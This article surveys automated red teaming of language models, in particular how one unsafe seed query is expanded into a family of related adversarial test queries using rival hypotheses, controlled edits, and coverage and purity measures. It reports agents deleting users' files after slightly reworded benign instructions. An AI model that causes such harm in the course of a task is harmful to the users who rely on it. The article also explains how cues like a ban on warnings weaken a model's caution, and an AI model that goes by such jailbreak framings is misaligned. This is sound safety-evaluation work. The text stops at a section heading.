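# Generating families of adversarial test queries from one unsafe example

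## From one unsafe answer to a set of related queries

Developers train large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, to decline some requests and handle others with care. The training leaves gaps, and eventually a tester or an ordinary user sends a query that produces a harmful answer. Correcting that answer is usually easy, but finding the other queries that would have gone wrong for the same reason is harder. Researchers have built automated systems to look for them. Starting from one unsafe example, a program proposes reasons why the query worked, tests them, and writes a set of related queries.

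Generating related test queries from one unsafe example is a branch of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines AI red teaming in its brief *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

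A jailbreak is a query that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to withhold, often by putting a plainly harmful request into another form. A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harm. The target model is whatever the evaluator is attacking, either the model alone or the model with its guardrail.

A judge then decides whether each reply is harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for phrases of refusal, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial queries that produce a harmful output, which in practice means an output the judge counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the "oracle" criterion it stands in for. Evaluators care whether a reply really is unacceptable, but they see only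 the judge's verdict.

The attack success rate a judge produces can differ widely from a human annotator's. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges common in the literature on the same replies from two models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand, which gave success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, though the difference between the models was statistically significant for only one of those judges. All eight agreed on 928 replies. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies the annotator had labelled harmful, so each of those 39 was missed by at least one judge. One annotator's labels can also be wrong, but the comparison shows how much a success rate can depend on the choice of judge.

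### An invented example

Suppose a user asks in a short verse whether it is all right to take two common medicines together, and tells the model to leave out any warnings. The combination is dangerous, but the model approves it in cheerful rhyme. This exchange is the seed, the unsafe example used to generate related queries.

Judging this case requires some knowledge of drug interactions. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would score a correct reply ("keep these two apart") as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal.

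A developer cannot tell from the seed alone why the model answered unsafely. The verse form or the instruction about warnings may have made the model less cautious than usual. Or the model may never have learned about this interaction, in which case it would also fail on a plain prose question. Each explanation implies a different set of related queries that would get unsafe answers, and a developer who fixes the wrong set leaves the actual failures in place.

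### The failure region

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Each query x therefore has some probability p(x) of producing a harmful output, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. The direct way to estimate p(x) is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. The researchers found that many queries have a small but non-zero p(x), below 0.01, including jailbreaks that the model refuses on almost every attempt. Such a query looks safe in a handful of trials, but if p(x) is exactly 0.01, someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

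The failure region is the set of all queries whose probability reaches some threshold t:

F = {x : p(x) ≥ t}

The evaluator chooses t. A value of 0.5 keeps only the queries that fail routinely, while 0.001 includes many more. F also depends on the judge and on the target model's settings, such as how much randomness it uses. A claim about the failure region therefore means little unless the evaluator states t, the judge and the settings.

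The term "failure region" comes from software testing. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses it to mean a cluster of inputs that make a faulty program fail. Each region has a failure rate, which measures its size, and a failure pattern, which describes its shape. Failing inputs form blocks or strips more often than scattered points. The failure rate and pattern exist before anyone runs a test, as *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) points out, but are unknown at that point.

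Unlike numbers, sentences have no obvious geometry, so it is less clear what it would mean for failing queries to lie close together. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) placed queries on a square by scoring how indirect each one was and how much authority the speaker claimed. It then divided the square into 625 cells and searched for the worst query in each. On the small open model Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 cells, and 370 of them contained a query above the paper's severity cut-off. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 filled cells did, with safe cells scattered among the unsafe ones. On GPT-5-Mini, none did.

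This is decent evidence that failures cluster in regions and that these regions differ between models. It is weaker evidence of how consistently a model fails within a region, because each cell records only the worst query found there. An unsafe cell may still consist mostly of queries that the model handles well.

It is easy to confuse F with three other sets:

- C, the queries that fit the category description. The description is a statement in words, such as "questions in verse about combining medicines".
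- The query family, which is the finite list that a generator actually writes from the description. It contains harmful queries, meaning ones the evaluator expects to produce a harmful output, and matched benign queries, which resemble them but which the model should answer.
- The queries that the developer's policy forbids the model to answer.

F and the forbidden set overlap only partly. A forbidden query that the model reliably refuses is outside F, while F also contains queries that no policy forbids. Asking whether two medicines can be taken together is a legitimate question, and the harm in the example comes from the wrong answer. Verma and colleagues recommend starting with AI companies' usage policies when defining harm, but they add that harmful behaviour can arise without malicious intent.

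*AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, has 1,000 families of four queries each: an openly harmful request, a harmless one close to it, a harmful one in disguise, and a harmless one that merely sounds suspicious. For the medicine seed, a matched harmless query could be the same verse about two medicines that are safe together, and a target model that refuses or blocks it is over-refusing.

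### Coverage and purity

Two numbers measure how well a category description fits the failure region, and both require a stated distribution D from which queries are drawn.

coverage = P(x is in C, given that x is in F)

purity = P(x is in F, given that x is in C)

Coverage, or recall, is the share of the failure region that the description includes. Low coverage means the family is too narrow. Purity, or precision, is the share of queries fitting the description that fail, and low purity means the family is too broad. Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A description that repeats the seed word for word has perfect purity but almost no coverage, while one that allows any query has perfect coverage but very low purity.

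A description can also be too narrow and too broad at once. Suppose that the real trigger in the medicine example is the instruction to leave out warnings, whatever form the question takes, and that the evaluator has settled on "questions in verse about combining medicines". Take 10,000 health queries from D, with these made-up counts:

| | In the failure region | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
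| Fits the description | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Does not fit | 160 | 9,740 | 9,900 |

Coverage is 40 out of 200, or 20%, because most of the failing queries are written in ordinary prose and ask for warnings to be left out. Purity is 40 out of 100, or 40%, because the other 60 queries in verse didn't mention warnings and got sound advice. A guardrail built on this description would miss four in five failures and would also block harmless queries in verse.

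If verse were four times as common in D, with everything else in the same proportions, purity would stay at 40% but coverage would rise to about half, even though neither the model nor the description had changed. The distribution therefore has to be explicit.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence when they estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies, which are more a waste of computing than a source of harm. They generated test queries from several artificial distributions, and the estimates varied substantially between them. They also observe that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but because it steers its search towards failures, it doesn't estimate how probable the queries that cause them are.

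An attack success rate therefore cannot replace purity and coverage. It estimates purity when measured on a fair sample of the queries that fit a description, but it doesn't measure coverage. A generator can also reach a very high rate by repeating one successful query.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) rewarded a language model for writing questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. In one setting, it succeeded more than 40% of the time. But its questions varied little, as 78% contained the word "invisible" and most of those were versions of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

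The literature also uses "coverage" in other senses, so the term is easy to misread. Munshi and colleagues use it to mean the share of cells in their grid for which they found any query at all. GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage by that measure, at 72%, even though they found no failures above the cut-off on that model.

### Why repairing the seed is not enough

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is a single failing query, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism. The seed is a failure case, while "the model drops its safety checks when the user asks for no warnings" would be a failure mode if it proved true. Failures with the same mechanism don't necessarily share a topic. For example, two verses about medicines can fail for different reasons, and a verse about medicines can fail for the same reason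 as a prose question about mixing cleaning products.

If the developer trains the model on the seed, or adds its wording to a blocklist, p(x) drops for that query and perhaps for close copies, but it may not change for the rest of F. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make the general point that a model can behave correctly on a fixed test and still fail under a slightly different framing. Running the seed again cannot distinguish a real repair from a memorised one, since both produce a safe reply. To tell them apart, the developer needs queries that were not used in the repair.

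### Starting from an example or from a policy

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to produce test queries in bulk, starting from a safety policy. A language model lists concepts that fall under the policy, then formats a request might take and regions of the world it might mention. The generator combines entries from these lists into queries. In a demonstration on dangerous and illegal activities, this produced 3,269 queries, and the researchers rated 92.5% of a small sample as useful for adversarial testing. The queries covered regions less evenly than the method suggests, with five place names accounting for 53% of all mentions of a region.

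In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue on principle for using policies rather than examples. A fixed list of forbidden requests cannot include every risk, it goes out of date when the rules change, and a model trained against it may improve its score by memorising it. A policy describes an entire class of violations in a few lines. Their coverage metric counts the combinations of policy category and language in which the generator finds enough distinct successes. It therefore measures breadth across the policies, but not how much of any one failure region the queries reach.

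These criticisms apply to fixed lists, and less to expansion from a seed, which is meant to move beyond the fixed example. The main difference between policy-first and example-first generation is the information each starts with. Policy-first generation starts with what the developer wants to prevent and has to find where, if anywhere, the model fails. It will also tend to miss failures that the policy's writers didn't foresee, such as an unsafe answer to a lawful question about medicines when the question is put in rhyme. Example-first generation starts with at least one confirmed point inside F but no information about how far the region extends. It can use its entire budget in one small area and miss a worse problem elsewhere.

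Wei and colleagues combine the two by starting from a curated set of seeds across six threat categories. A method that finds many variants of one jailbreak scores poorly on their measures of coverage and diversity. That is sensible for a survey of everything wrong with a model, but a developer trying to fix one particular vulnerability needs those variants.

### How the method developed, and its steps

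Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 such replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They also gave the generator questions that had drawn offensive replies as examples to imitate, an early form of expansion from known failures. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, had a language model sort failures into categories described in words and write new instances from each description. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used expansion for defence, generating variants of a few observed jailbreaks to block the whole class before attackers could adapt them.

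Put together, these pieces give a procedure with the following steps.

1. Fix the target model, its settings, the judge and the threshold, and send the seed many times to estimate its p(x).
2. Write several rival hypotheses, each a testable claim about which feature of the seed causes the harmful output.
3. Edit the seed one feature at a time and see how p(x) changes, discarding the hypotheses that fail.
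4. Turn the surviving hypothesis into a category description and generate harmful queries from it. Structural variation changes the form of the query (its framing, format, register or language) and keeps the request. Topical variation changes the subject or request and keeps the form.
5. Write matched benign queries alongside the harmful ones, and check that every label is right.
6. Estimate coverage and purity under a stated distribution, and widen or tighten the description accordingly.
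7. Use part of the family to repair the model or its guardrail, then measure attack success and over-refusal on queries kept out of the repair.

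## Writing rival hypotheses about why the query worked

### Confirming the seed

A single harmful output shows that p(x), the probability that the query produces one, is above zero, but not whether it is 0.9 or 0.001. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much the replies to one prompt can vary. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 adversarial prompts, and drew ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every reply from 0, for a safe or irrelevant one, to 1, for one that was both harmful and useful. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75.

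The prompts with no variation probably include many that the models refused every time. A seed can't be one of those, because it has produced an unsafe response at least once. Unstable prompts are therefore likely to be more common among seeds than they were in this experiment.

A selection effect can also make a query look more effective than it is. A tester who sends 1,000 different queries, each with a 1% chance of a harmful output, will see about ten harmful outputs. Each query that produced one still has a 99% chance of getting a safe reply on the next attempt. The evaluator should therefore estimate p(x) from new samples and exclude the output that first drew attention to the seed.

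Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeats. Angell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies even at that setting. A zero temperature also changes the target model, since ordinary users may get a version that runs at a higher one.

The researchers summarise the ten scores by their average and their maximum. The maximum is a sensible measure of worst-case risk. The average is more useful for working out why a query succeeds, because a change of wording that cuts the failure rate from 60% to 30% would almost always leave the maximum over 30 replies unchanged.

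Suppose the evaluator sends the medicine verse 30 more times, each time in a new conversation, and someone who knows about the interaction reads the replies. Eighteen approve the combination and 12 advise against it. The estimated rate of harmful replies is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. With six harmful replies out of ten, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be about 31% to 83%. Thirty samples, the number per prompt in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), are enough to rule out a rare accident but not to establish that p(x) exceeds 0.5. An evaluator who has set the threshold there would need more.

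Most seeds may well survive this kind of check. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. They took 152 instructions that had each led the agent Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm and ran each one five more times. A language model judged 57.6% of the new runs harmful, and 87.5% of the instructions caused harm at least once more. The other 19 instructions weren't necessarily flukes, because an instruction that causes harm 30% of the time will still produce five harmless runs in a row about one time in six.

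### The parts of a hypothesis

After confirming that the seed query reproduces the failure, the evaluator needs candidate explanations for it. "It was the rhyme" is a start, but it is too vague to test. A usable hypothesis identifies the suspected feature of the query and the condition under which that feature has its effect. It also predicts how often the model will fail on untested queries and specifies a result that would refute it.

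For the medicine verse, a full version might read: "The verse form makes the model approve dangerous combinations of medicines, so new verses about other dangerous pairs, with no instruction about warnings, will produce harmful answers about as often as the seed does. If 30 such verses produce only two or three harmful answers, the hypothesis is wrong."

The result that would refute a hypothesis is the easiest part to leave out, and it is much harder to write honestly once the results are in. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an automated system in which one program has to commit to a falsifiable hypothesis before another writes the attack.

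Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* offers a more detailed standard. A diffing agent is a program that sends prompts to two models and reports how their behaviour differs. The team's instructions tell it to look for hypotheses with five properties:

- Systematic: the pattern holds across repeated samples and across different prompts.
- General: it predicts behaviour on prompts the agent hasn't tried.
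- Interesting: it would be new or surprising to a researcher.
- Appropriately abstract: it applies to more than a few prompts, but not to everything.
- Conditional: it specifies both what the behaviour is and exactly when it occurs.

Four of these requirements apply directly to explaining a seed. The one about abstraction is an informal version of the balance between coverage and purity. Being "interesting" matters less, because a developer has to fix failures with dull causes too.

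The agent also starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are identical, and must find evidence strong enough to reject it at the 5% level. Its instructions warn about randomness, small samples and the tendency to seek confirming evidence, and they allow "no difference found" as a valid result. For a seed, the natural null hypothesis is that the model gives this wrong answer equally often however the user words the query.

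The team tested the agents against known answers by giving a model hidden instructions to behave oddly under a certain trigger, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The agents were generally much better at identifying the odd behaviour than its trigger. In a related test with subtler behaviours, one agent noticed that a model had changed how it indented code, but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. Google DeepMind cautions that the gap may reflect the particular triggers and behaviours it chose. If the gap is real, it is a problem for expansion from a seed, where the evaluator already knows the behaviour and needs to find the trigger.

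Some mistakes in identifying the trigger are harmless. In one case the true trigger was a prompt of under 30 words, and the agent reported a prompt of under about 175 characters. That was the wrong feature, but prompts in ordinary English that meet one limit nearly always meet the other, so either description would generate much the same queries.

### Four rivals for the medicine verse

The invented example allows at least four explanations.

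The query may have worked because it was written in verse. A model may respond to a rhyming request as it would to a creative exercise, where factual accuracy matters less.

The query may have worked because of the ban on warnings. The correct answer to this question is a warning, so a model that follows the instruction literally can offer little except approval.

The query may have worked because of its topic, if the model has learned too little about combining medicines. This is the null hypothesis from above, since it implies that the wording made no difference.

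The query may have worked only because it combined the verse with the ban. With either one alone, the model might still have been cautious enough to mention the danger.

These explanations make different predictions about three queries that keep the same pair of medicines and change only the form. They also lead to different families:

| Hypothesis | Verse, no ban | Prose, with ban | Prose, no ban | Family to generate |
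|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | About 60% | Low | Low | Questions in verse about dangers, with or without a ban on warnings |
| Ban | Low | About 60% | Low | Questions about dangers that ban warnings, in any form |
| Topic | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% | Questions about combining medicines, in any form |
| Verse and ban together | Low | Low | Low | Questions in verse about dangers that also ban warnings |

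The evaluator should replace "low" with a number, such as 10%, before sending anything.

All four hypotheses predict a rate of about 60% for the seed, so drawing more samples of it cannot distinguish between them. Close relatives of the seed don't help either. A new verse that bans warnings and is about the same two medicines belongs to all four families, so the developer would learn nothing about the cause however many such verses succeeded.

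The right fix also depends on which hypothesis is true. Better information about medicines would help if the topic caused the failure, but it might change little if the ban did, because the model may already know that the combination is dangerous.

The families in the table cover more than the three predictions can support. The verse hypothesis could be true for medicines and false for cleaning products or electrical repairs, so applying it to each new subject makes another prediction. The topic hypothesis is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be wrong about medicines in general or only about this pair.

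The list of four hypotheses is incomplete. The query might also have worked because the verse is short and informal, or because asking whether something is "all right" invites a yes. An evaluator whose results contradict all four has still learned something, whereas one who started with a single hypothesis may keep adjusting it to fit the results.

### From collected failures to named categories

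An evaluator with one seed has to think of rival hypotheses by reading the seed closely. Systems that start with many failures can ask a language model what the failures have in common. Tong and colleagues built an early example, MultiMon, in 2023. It targeted CLIP, a model whose text encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers that many image generators use. If CLIP gives almost the same numbers to two sentences with different meanings, the generator will tend to produce the same picture for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

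MultiMon first collected failures by comparing sentences from two existing collections and keeping the pairs that CLIP encoded similarly but a second language model rated as different in meaning. This produced about 34,000 pairs from one collection and 2.1 million from the other, without generating any images. MultiMon used the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP encodings in the next step.

MultiMon then showed those pairs to a language model and asked for the general types of failure they revealed, described specifically enough that someone could reliably produce new examples from the descriptions. GPT-4 found 14 types across the two collections, Claude found 11 and GPT-3.5 found eight. GPT-4's list included ignoring negation, confusing "few" with "many", and losing track of who did what to whom. The results also depended on the collection, as CLIP's confusion of past, present and future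 emerged from only one of them and its trouble with numbers only from the other.

In the last step, GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs from each description, and the researchers counted how many of them CLIP also encoded too similarly. The success rate was at least 75% for seven of GPT-4's 14 patterns, and 100% for negation. For "homonyms", meaning words with more than one meaning, only one of the 82 pairs (1.2%) succeeded, even though it is easy to believe that a text encoder would confuse the two meanings of "bat".

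That result is less decisive than it looks because the success rate also depends on which model writes the pairs. When Claude wrote them from the same description, 51.1% succeeded. On the pattern about "few" and "many", GPT-4 had scored 98.7%, but GPT-3.5 scored 0%. A low rate can mean that the description is wrong or that the generator is bad at following it, so an evaluator should read some of the generated queries before discarding a hypothesis.

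In one of two control experiments on how much the collected failures contributed, the researchers asked GPT-4 for likely failures without showing it any pairs. It found only two of the 14 patterns, and the average success rate was 29.3%. So when GPT-4 did see the pairs, it wasn't simply repeating what it already knew about such systems.

For the second control, the researchers gave the language model random pairs instead of failures and left the other steps unchanged. The model still produced categories, and the pairs generated from them looked plausible. A language model asked for patterns will supply some, whether or not its examples contain any. Two of the researchers then labelled the resulting images without knowing which version had produced each pair. About 80% of MultiMon's pairs led to at least one wrong image, compared with about 20% of the control's.

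### Naming the causes of harm by computer-use agents

Jones and colleagues applied a similar process to failures that are closer to the medicine example, because the user asks for nothing harmful. They began with 66 ordinary computer tasks. A language model reworded each instruction slightly to make a particular harm more likely, while keeping the request realistic and innocent. If the agent completed the task safely, the language model used the record to reword the instruction again, up to ten times. One reworded instruction asked the agent to merge two spreadsheets and then clean up the desktop, and the agent deleted the originals.

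Hundreds of successes are hard to learn from individually, so the researchers had GPT-5 organise them in three stages. It first summarised each case, including the change in wording, the strategy behind it and a hypothesis about why it led to harm. To form the hypothesis, GPT-5 had to compare the successful wording with earlier failed attempts. It then sorted the summaries into categories a few at a time, adding a new category when no existing one fitted.

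Finally, it merged only those categories that shared the same root cause. The instructions require a similar cue in the wording, the same flawed logic in the agent, and a similar harmful consequence. They also rule out "ambiguity" as a category name because it is too broad to identify any pattern in the input. One recommended name is "aggressive task urgency", for wording that pressures the agent, such as "immediately".

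The 87 successes for Claude 4.5 Opus yielded 30 categories and then 13 clusters, and the 437 for Claude 4.5 Haiku yielded 99 categories and then 29 clusters. The largest cluster was similar for both agents. In these cases, a request for a tidy final result led the agent to delete files that the user would have wanted to keep. This cluster accounted for 31 of the Opus successes and 100 of the Haiku successes.

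The merging rule works well for seeds because it doesn't group failures by topic. Suppose a ban on warnings also led the model to approve a dangerous mixture of cleaning products in reply to a prose question. The rule would group that failure with the medicine verse, because the cue, the logic and the kind of harm all match.

But the rule requires the evaluator to know the flawed logic, which is what's in dispute. GPT-5 had to infer it from a record of the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. The condition about harm can also separate failures that have the same cause. If the ban on warnings leads to bad advice about both investments and medicines, the consequences differ, but a developer would want a single repair.

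Cluster size counts successful queries, so it also depends on how often the language model generated that kind of wording. Requests to clean up may dominate because agents handle them badly, or because the language model generated many of them.

### What several failures reveal

A single seed can't show which of its features caused the failure, because they are all present at once. If the evaluator lists four candidate features of the medicine verse, such as the verse form, the ban on warnings, the topic and the informal tone, any of 15 combinations of one or more might be responsible. Suppose the developer also finds the formally worded prose question about cleaning products. The ban on warnings is the only one of the four features that both failures share, which suggests that the ban is responsible, as long as the two failures have the same cause.

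That assumption is safer with more failures, which is one reason to ask for a collection of them. For example, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail-updating system that requires at least 30 examples with each description of a new jailbreak technique.

Successful attacks alone can still mislead, however many there are. If every successful attack a team collects is in verse, perhaps because the team was testing verse, the form will look essential. Similar queries that got safe answers help to correct this, and Jones and colleagues' summaries draw on them by comparing successful attacks with failed attempts. An evaluator with only one seed has no other successful attacks or failed attempts to compare it with, and must create both.

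### Explanations written after the event

Language models can write fluent explanations that fit the known facts but aren't true. GPT-5 wrote all its hypotheses about the computer-use agents after the harm had occurred, from a prompt that presented each case as a success. Three annotators checked 69 of the Haiku cases and rejected 23% of them by majority vote, often because the behaviour wasn't really harmful or because the instruction had more or less asked for it. The researchers removed the rejected cases from their analysis, but humans never checked most of the 437 cases. If the same error rate held among those, GPT-5 wrote explanations for roughly 90 agent failures that weren't genuine.

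Better evidence doesn't remove the problem entirely. Karvonen and colleagues have a model run experiments before it writes its explanations, but they still don't treat the explanations as ground truth because many are probably partly wrong.

The medicine verse shows how easily such a story can arise. Suppose the evaluator gives a language model all 30 replies and asks why some were harmful. The model's answer might be that the ban on warnings caused the failures, since the 18 harmful replies obeyed it and the 12 safe ones broke it. That pattern is real, but it would appear under any of the four hypotheses, because a safe reply has to warn the user and therefore break the ban, whatever made the other replies harmful.

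The same query produced 18 failures and 12 safe replies, which is hard to explain with any simple hypothesis. "The rhyme distracted the model" would explain 30 failures just as well as 18. Unlike that explanation, a hypothesis that predicts the failure rate for a different query could be proved wrong by testing that query. Google DeepMind's team expects that using separate agents to propose and validate hypotheses would substantially reduce false findings, since its own agents did both jobs in a single run.

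## Testing a hypothesis by editing the query

The evaluator can use controlled edits to test the predictions that distinguish the four explanations for the medicine verse. The evaluator changes one feature of the seed, keeps everything else the same, sends the edited query as many times as the original, and compares how often each version produces a harmful reply. If removing the ban on warnings stops most of the failures, the ban was helping to cause them.

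Comparing a model's responses to a query and an edited version of it follows the logic of any controlled experiment. This method suits language models well because an evaluator can send both versions to the same model, in new conversations, as often as the budget allows, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

The hard part is changing only one feature. A careless rewrite of the verse as prose might also make it longer and more formal, and might drop the phrase "all right", which encourages the model to agree. Any of those changes could lower the failure rate, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the drop to removing the rhyme. A careful rewrite keeps the casual wording and the length, and removes only the rhyme, the rhythm and the line breaks. Similarly, deleting the ban also leaves the query with one fewer instruction, so the evaluator can replace the ban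 with a harmless instruction, such as a request for British spelling.

Thirty replies to one prose version give the failure rate for that version, but other prose versions may fail at different rates. Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which minor changes to a prompt altered the output for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna". Collecting ten replies to each of three prose versions requires no more replies than collecting 30 to one. If the three failure rates differ widely, something other than the verse form is affecting them.

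### The medicine verse as a two-by-two test

The verse form and the ban can each be present or absent, which makes four versions of the query. The evaluator sends each version 30 times, and someone who knows about the interaction reads the replies. The seed's 18 harmful replies come from the earlier check that the failure was real. All the counts are invented.

| | With the ban on warnings | Without the ban |
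|---|---|---|
| Verse | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Prose | 15 of 30 (50%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

Removing the ban from the verse cuts the failure rate by 50 percentage points. Turning the verse into prose while keeping the ban cuts it by only 10. Both figures come from small samples, so each needs a margin of error. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n replies, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

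(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For the ban, the part under the root is (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 30 = 0.011, which gives a margin of about 21 points, so the ban adds between about 29 and 71 points. For the verse form, the margin is about 25 points, so its effect could be anything from a 15-point reduction to a 35-point increase. The formula is rough when a count is as low as two or three, but a 50-point effect is large enough to be clear despite that imprecision.

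The topic hypothesis predicted a rate of about 60% in every cell. When the user asks plainly, the model gives sound advice 28 times out of 30, so it can evidently identify the combination as dangerous. Training it on more information about medicines would probably help little.

Both results contradict the verse hypothesis. It predicted a failure rate of about 60% for the verse without the ban, but the evaluator found 10%. It also predicted a low rate for prose with the ban, but the evaluator found 50%. The 50% result also contradicts the idea that the model fails only when verse and the ban occur together.

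The ban hypothesis predicted a failure rate of about 60% for prose with the ban and low rates for both versions without it. Prose with the ban produced 15 failures in 30, which gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 67% and so includes the predicted 60%. Both versions without the ban had rates at or below 10%, which the evaluator had set as the limit for "low". The ban hypothesis is the only one of the four that fits the results.

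The surviving hypothesis may not be the full explanation, since verse may still make the ban somewhat more effective. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of 25 points, and narrowing that margin to 10 points would take about 190 replies per cell. The evaluator may reasonably decide not to collect them, because a family of questions that ban warnings "in any form" already includes verse. The two failures in plain prose also matter if the evaluator has set a low threshold for the failure region. At a threshold of 0.01, even the plain question may belong to that region.

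### Why the fourth cell matters

An evaluator in a hurry might remove only the ban, then only the verse, and never test plain prose without the ban. The result of the omitted test sometimes changes the conclusion.

Suppose either feature alone were enough to make the model fail. The model would then fail 60% of the time on the seed, on the verse without the ban, and on the prose with it. An evaluator who removed only one feature at a time would see no change and conclude that neither mattered. Testing the plain version, which has neither feature, would correct the mistake because the failure rate would be close to zero.

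Using all four cells also makes better use of the data, since all 120 replies count towards both comparisons. The ban adds about 47 points averaged over verse and prose, and verse adds about 7 points averaged over queries with and without the ban, each with a margin of 14. These averages can mislead when one feature changes the effect of the other, so the evaluator should look at the separate cells first. Here the ban adds 50 points in verse and 43 in prose. The difference of 7 has a margin of about 29, so the test could easily miss a moderate interaction.

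The number of replies needed grows quickly with the number of features. Four features make 16 versions, or 480 replies at 30 each. Rare failures require even more replies. If the seed fails 5% of the time and the right edit would lower that to 1%, the evaluator needs about 280 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Thirty replies per version would rarely detect it, because even the unedited seed would be expected to fail only once or twice.

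### A judge that decides the result in advance

All these counts depend on what the judge treats as harmful, and counting every reply without a warning as harmful would have made the test invalid. An evaluator might choose that definition because the right answer to the medicine question is a warning. But the ban forbids warnings, so any reply that obeys it would count as harmful, including one that declines to answer and sends the user to a pharmacist. The ban would raise the measured rate even if it never led the model to approve anything dangerous, so the ban hypothesis would be true by definition.

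Repeating the test with two medicines that are safe together would expose the problem, because this judge would still report far more "harm" in the queries with the ban, even though no warning is needed.

A sound question for the judge doesn't refer to either of the features under test. For example, the judge could decide whether the reply tells the user that it is acceptable to take these two medicines together, which is a question that applies to all four versions. The evaluator can still record warnings under a separate label. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) lists whether an answer is harmful, whether it contains a warning and whether it is a refusal as separate features.

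### CHIVE, an automated version of the edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that runs thousands of controlled edits. A counterfactual here is a version of the prompt that differs from the real one in some stated way. The system works in four steps.

1. Sample: CHIVE collects 30 replies from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
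2. Screen: An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behaviour in a single reply. The wording of that question never changes afterwards.
3. Investigate: The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of replies, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every reply.
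4. Verify: An independent judge reads the record and scores, from 1 to 10, how well the experiments support the explanation. It checks that the question fairly captures the behaviour, that each edit changed what its description claims, and that the experiments isolate the proposed cause.

The judge is independent only in the sense that it takes no part in the investigation. In the main runs, the judge and the investigator were both Claude Opus 4.6, so they may share blind spots. For their evaluation data, the researchers kept only investigations that averaged at least 8 across five such judgements.

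In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain code that included a function for producing random whole numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max". Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

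The investigator also changed each name separately, which produced something close to a two-by-two test:

| | "min" kept | "min" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "max" kept | 87% wrong | 7% wrong |
| "max" replaced | 17% wrong | 3% wrong |

Neither name does much alone, but together they mislead the model almost every time. The same pattern in the medicine example would have supported the hypothesis that verse and ban work only in combination. (The replacement for "min" was "offset" in one cell and "b" in the other, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

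Another experiment ruled out the possibility that the longer program around the function had confused Gemma, which still got the range wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. The investigator also tried other names. Gemma made the error 57% of the time with "upper" and "lower" and 20% with "range" and "offset", so the error became more common as the names suggested limits more strongly. An effect that rises and falls with its supposed cause is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

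### Why the researchers don't trust the explanations

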